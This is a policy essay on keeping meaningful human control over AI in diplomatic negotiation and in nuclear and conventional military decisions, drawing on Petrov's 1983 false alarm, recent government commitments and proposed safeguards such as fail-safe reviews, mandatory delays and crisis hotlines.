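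Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) raises a problem about consent. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without asking the owners to approve any deal. The agents made 186 deals in the market whose results counted. People were broadly satisfied, though one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

In two parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or weaker version of Claude to represent them. The weaker agents got worse prices. One sold a broken bicycle for $38, while a stronger agent got $65 for it from the same buyer. Yet people rated deals made by either version as almost equally fair, and of the 28 who had the stronger version in one market and the weaker in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. A government with a weaker negotiator might similarly approve a bad settlement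 without knowing it, and its successor might refuse to honour the deal once someone discovered the disadvantage.

Governments are already using AI to prepare for talks. In late November 2026 the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said he had asked AI how a draft agreement could better reflect Russia's position, according to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*. But he said that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world", as AzerNEWS's *Dmitriev* reported. Mediators also seem to want AI to do only part of the work. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. It recommends using AI for tasks such as translation, exploring scenarios and monitoring agreements, while people keep control of political judgement and building trust.

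A government could keep its consent to a deal meaningful by setting limits beforehand, letting AI agents search for terms within them, and having ministers approve the result. A record of every offer would let a parliament or court hold those ministers to account. The agents would find terms faster, but ministers would still need time to understand the deal and persuade allies or voters to accept it. Two AI agents might have taken only seconds to find the deal to remove missiles from Cuba and Turkey, but the leaders would still have needed to know that Kennedy stood behind the offer and that Khrushchev would keep it secret.

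## Human control of nuclear and military decisions

Leaders who approve an attack without time to understand it control it only formally, as do ministers who approve an agreement in the same way. Several nuclear powers have promised that a human will always take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, but few have explained what that human must know or be able to do. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 gives some idea of what is required.

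### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' signals. His computers rated the report as highly reliable, and within minutes they reported four more launches. Petrov had to judge whether the alarm was genuine. His superiors could pass a warning up to the general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, but Petrov told them the alarm was false.

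Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's operating instructions, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, though real missiles might not yet have risen above their horizon. Still, he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

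People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He may have done so, but this is unproven. He could not launch anything himself. Officers above him might have waited a few more minutes for radar data, and Soviet leaders might not have answered five missiles with an all-out attack. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were so bad that Andropov might have believed the warning.

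Petrov's case does not prove that people generally judge better than machines, either. He thought that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. His best argument was that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and a programmer could have written that rule into the software. We admire his decision partly because he turned out to be right. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* also rejected their system's output, and they were wrong. It is more useful to ask what allowed Petrov to correct the error.

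### What a person needs to be in control

A person has effective control over a decision if they would normally approve a justified action and stop an unjustified one. One requirement is time. Petrov had a few minutes, which was enough to find out what the radars showed. Isabelle Williams warns in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI could speed up a crisis until people have to rely on AI to keep up.

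Having more time to decide helps little without independent information. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with radar data and with what he knew about American strategy. A president who asks an aide to check an AI assessment learns nothing new if the aide asks the same system.

Someone who doubts a machine's output also needs a realistic alternative to acting on it. Petrov could report a malfunction, and his superiors could wait. A president would find it harder to wait if the only plans in front of him were for attacks and his land-based missiles might be destroyed within ten minutes. In a decision to start a war, the alternatives have to include talks and other peaceful measures, because an official who can only accept or reject a proposed air strike cannot make sure that force is a last resort.

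People must also be able to refuse. Petrov's job was to judge the alarm, but officers further down the chain have much less freedom. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him. It had a reason, since deterrence would suffer if every launch officer made his own inquiries, but its response meant that launch crews were not a check on the president's judgement.

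Finally, someone has to be accountable for the decision, including for approving it too readily. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. An officer who expects to be punished for hesitating, but not for passing on a false warning, will learn to pass warnings on. After a nuclear war there might be nobody left to hold a president to account, so most of the scrutiny has to come beforehand, from people who can examine the procedures and demand changes.

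### Approving everything

A person can approve every action and still have almost no control. Suppose an AI system sends a headquarters 80 recommendations an hour and one officer has to approve each of them, which leaves 45 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the officer can check only 12 an hour and will have to approve the other 68 unchecked. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, there will be four bad ones an hour, and an officer who picks 12 at random to check will catch an average of 0.6 of them and approve the other 3.4.

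Rejecting some recommendations doesn't prove that an officer is in control. Suppose 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. Officer A approves 95 per cent of good and bad recommendations alike, so 5 per cent of those he approves are still wrong. Officer B approves 95 per cent of the good ones but only 20 per cent of the bad ones, so only about 1 per cent of the approved recommendations are wrong. B's overall approval rate is 91 per cent, so anyone who saw only the overall rates would think the two officers were doing much the same job.

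An armed force could measure how often officers miss errors by planting some in an exercise. If an officer caught 14 planted errors in a row, the force could be 95 per cent confident that he misses fewer than one in five. But officers may be more alert if they know they are in an exercise, and hiding a test from a nuclear warning centre would be dangerous, as the false alarm of November 1979 showed.

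"Human in the loop" is therefore a minimum requirement, which A satisfies just as well as B does.

### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

Erskine and Miller quote several of the main promises on nuclear decisions. The table also includes an American statute and a UN General Assembly resolution. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international conferences.

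| Commitment | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | "maintain human control" of nuclear decisions | Political statement |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Non-binding; 61 states supported it |
| US nuclear planning guidance, 2024 | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Executive policy |
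| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political understanding |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out those decisions | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation |

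The wording matters because AI is much more likely to inform a nuclear decision than to make one. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. If the Soviet Union had replaced Petrov with software and left the final order to Andropov, it would have complied with their statement. The American guidance and the REAIM blueprint also require human involvement in actions "critical to informing" the decision, and judging a missile warning is surely one of those. But each government decides for itself which actions are critical, and an officer who passed on every alarm without checking it would count as involved.

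The American statute is the only binding law in the table, but it is weaker than it sounds. Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, but set no penalty and did not say which systems would breach the policy. The statute usefully covers the checking of orders as well as their execution, since a forged order could be as dangerous as an automated one. The planning guidance dates from the Biden administration, and a president can replace it without Congress's approval.

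Support for the international commitments is uneven. China attended the 2024 REAIM conference but did not endorse the blueprint. At the next conference, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not. An early version of an American-led declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before other states joined in November.

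The vote on Resolution 80/23 was even more divided. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next month. The United States, Britain and France had promised human control in 2022, but they voted against the resolution calling for it, as did Russia. The three may have objected to other parts of the text, or to the Assembly telling them how to run their nuclear forces, so their votes don't show that they want automated launches. But states that resist even a recommendation are unlikely to accept inspections soon. Russia, one of the two largest nuclear powers, has joined none of the commitments in the table.

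### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, China, and the two then met Vladimir Putin. The White House (*U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026) and the Chinese government published the three leaders' joint declaration that day. It has four short points, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The last reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but the declaration does not mention AI.

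The declaration does not commit the three countries to much else either. They announced no arms-control talks or timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the sentence on nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and notes that the leaders of five nuclear powers repeated it 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The promised dialogue could still be useful. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China has long refused to join three-way reductions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each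 for the other two. Rules on AI in warning systems would not require China to limit its warheads, so they might be an easier place to start.

The understanding on military AI came from the separate meeting between Trump and Xi, and almost everything known about it comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by "SI" (superintelligence), the Trump administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

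These sentences describe different rules. A requirement for human involvement in any military decision made by AI would cover every shot by a ship's automatic defence gun. A rule about major operations would not cover such guns, and might not cover an armed underwater vehicle that sinks a single ship. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also a low standard, since officer A in the earlier example was involved in everything. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

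The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is a proposal about AI in general, with no mention of military decisions or of Trump agreeing to it. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), attributes the same sentence to Xi and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

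VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks. By contrast, both governments published the nuclear understanding between Biden and Xi in November 2024. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference, but the White House had not answered a request for details when *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) was published.

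Bessent may have described a private agreement accurately, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more specific. His account is at least consistent with China's public position. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relations, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The rule will be much more credible if that plan includes it and defines "major".

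### Rules for conventional force

The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some systems, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against attacks too fast for its crew.

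It makes sense for the directive to be looser than the nuclear rule, because someone who had to approve every interception would let some missiles through. But the directive is also weaker in law, because it is a department's policy, which the department can change or waive. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to protect human judgement, accountability and skills in the armed forces, but Congress had passed neither by late November, Frudd reports. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

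All these rules are about weapons. Erskine and Miller argue that there is a "regulatory blind spot" around software that helps leaders decide whether to go to war. The American-led declaration of November 2023, which 51 countries had joined by the end of that month, discusses military AI as weapons and refers to the law on how states may fight, not on when they may go to war. UN talks on autonomous weapons have the same limits.

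Erskine and Miller suggest several reasons why negotiators have paid little attention to AI in decisions to go to war. A program that summarises intelligence does not look like a weapon, and officials can use the same language model to plan a war or write a press release. National security discussions are secret, and governments do not want outsiders regulating how they reach decisions. Negotiators may also have failed to imagine AI being used directly in these decisions, since such use is still largely speculative. Erskine and Miller see some early signs of change. The 2024 REAIM blueprint lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, and refers to the UN Charter. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked for governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

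The UN Charter forbids aggression whether a person or an AI system suggested it, and an AI forecast is no defence. But there is no procedural rule that applies before the war begins. The general nuclear promises don't provide one, because they would allow a president to start a conventional war based on an AI assessment that nobody had checked.

A national legislature could require any cabinet paper proposing the use of force to state where AI contributed, name an official who had checked that part against the original evidence, and list the peaceful alternatives. A committee that already handles secrets could inspect the papers afterwards. An international treaty requiring the same would be nearly impossible to enforce. Leaders would object that the requirement slows them down and exposes private advice, and emergencies would need an exception. A government determined to fight could lie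 in the paper, but the false statement would then be on record with someone's name beside it.

### Safeguards a state can adopt alone

*AI and Nuclear Command*, which the Arms Control Association published in November 2026, argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards. States could adopt some of the proposed safeguards before reaching an agreement.

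The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how its weapons and related systems might cause an accidental or unauthorised launch. The United States held one from 1990 to 1992, under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Reviewers could identify where AI is already used in these systems, which Williams thinks governments understand poorly, and the review would make someone accountable for the result. Reviewers could also examine whether officers have time to check the software's output.

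Foreign governments could not read the secret findings, but they could see whether a review had taken place, how independent the reviewers were, and perhaps an unclassified summary. This would give them some reassurance but not proof. Reviews cost money and risk exposing weaknesses, but a more serious difficulty is that AI changes quickly. If a supplier updates a model every month, a review every five years will examine one version in sixty. Williams herself doubts that reviewers can still assume a technology can be adequately tested. Reviews would therefore have to take place after major updates as well as on a fixed schedule, and reviewers would need the power to recommend removing a system they could not test.

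Separating the warning systems would protect the kind of independent information that Petrov had. For instance, a state could allow AI in its satellite network but keep it out of the radar network, and show officers both results side by side. Engineers could test the separation by feeding a false signal into one network and checking that it did not affect the other. An adversary would be unable to verify most of this for itself.

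Keeping the networks separate has a drawback, because combined software can detect a faint attack that neither network would report alone. If officers insist on two separate alarms, they will also miss more real attacks. With the sensors in the earlier worked example, requiring both alarms would raise the share of missed attacks from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. That increase seems worth accepting for fewer false alarms if a state has submarines that can retaliate the next day, but a state with only a few vulnerable missiles may disagree.

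A more ambitious version would give each side access to the other's warnings. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches, but it never opened. Schelling similarly suggested that a state could benefit from improving its enemy's warning system.

Of the proposals, a mandatory delay bears most directly on last resort. For nuclear weapons, this could mean a rule against launching on warning alone, or keeping warheads apart from missiles so that nobody could launch in minutes. An attack might destroy the roughly 400 land-based missiles of the United States, but more than half of its deployed warheads are on submarines, so it could wait and still be able to retaliate. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, and a smaller nuclear power might lose nearly its whole arsenal, so the same rule is much riskier for some states than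 for others.

A rule that exists only in orders or software is almost impossible for an outsider to check. Warheads stored apart from their missiles are easier to verify because inspectors could count them, though this would mean visiting some of the country's most secret sites. The main objection to this kind of delay is that it could fail in a crisis. Once one side began putting its warheads back on its missiles, the other would have to follow, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike, much as in the mobilisations of 1914.

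Delay would be simpler before a conventional war of choice. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. A law could instead require 48 hours between a formal proposal to attack and the order, unless the country or its forces were already under attack. Congress could check compliance from dated documents. Commanders would lose some surprise, and more people might die if the enemy used the time to prepare or went on killing civilians. Governments would also stretch the exception. Even so, a two-day wait would have kept Kennedy from ordering an attack on Cuba at the meeting where he favoured one.

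### Safeguards that need the adversary

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them, according to The Straits Times.

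One of Jiang's proposals is a military hotline for AI incidents. If a defensive program reacted to suspicious activity and the other country took the reaction for an attack, officials could call to explain that it was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The call would restore some independent information to the other country and, if it believed the caller, some time to decide. The two countries could send test messages to check that the line works. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after a crisis in which letters between their leaders took hours to arrive.

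A hotline between the United States and China may go unanswered in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. This is a reason to authorise duty officers in advance to share certain facts, such as whether a system has malfunctioned. The hotline is still worth having because it costs very little.

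The September summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether it would cover military systems or who would answer it.

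Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different amounts of autonomy. One navy might think it had control if a captain switched on the automatic mode that morning, while another might require an officer to approve every shot. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether a government has broken its promise, though having one would not give anyone more time or information. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that if governments do not define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders may come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

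Negotiators risk spending years on the definition of human control. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. A strict definition might outlaw useful missile defences, and a vague one would make almost anything look acceptable. Liao complains that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Starting with those might be quicker. Officials could take a dozen cases, such as a sonar and jamming encounter between two states' underwater vehicles, and agree who must approve each action and what evidence they must see first. Joint exercises could then show whether both sides understood the agreement in the same way, though not whether they would keep to it in secret.

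The last group of proposals would protect nuclear command systems from AI attacks. Jiang would forbid AI to attack them autonomously or to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or its most important infrastructure. Both rules would reduce the chance that a malfunctioning program disables a warning system and leaves the victim with minutes to guess who did it and why. But Sisson's rule would still allow a person to order the attack, and the officers who lost their warning system would be in just as much danger as if AI had started it.

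A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command systems would therefore protect more than a ban on only those carried out without human approval at each step. It would also be easier to verify in one respect. A state that finds foreign code in its network can rarely tell whether a human approved each step, but under a complete ban it would not need to know. It would still have to identify the country responsible, and accusing the wrong one could start the crisis that the ban was meant to prevent.

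Intelligence agencies would lose the most from a complete ban, because they want to know what is happening inside an adversary's nuclear forces, and that knowledge can be reassuring as well as threatening. Armed forces would also object, because some communications networks carry both conventional and nuclear orders, and a ban could take away their right to disrupt an enemy's conventional operations. A state might even mix the two deliberately to put its whole network off limits. Governments could avoid this by protecting only the networks used exclusively for nuclear orders and warnings, which would give each side a reason to separate its nuclear and conventional communications. They would first have to tell their rivals which networks those were.
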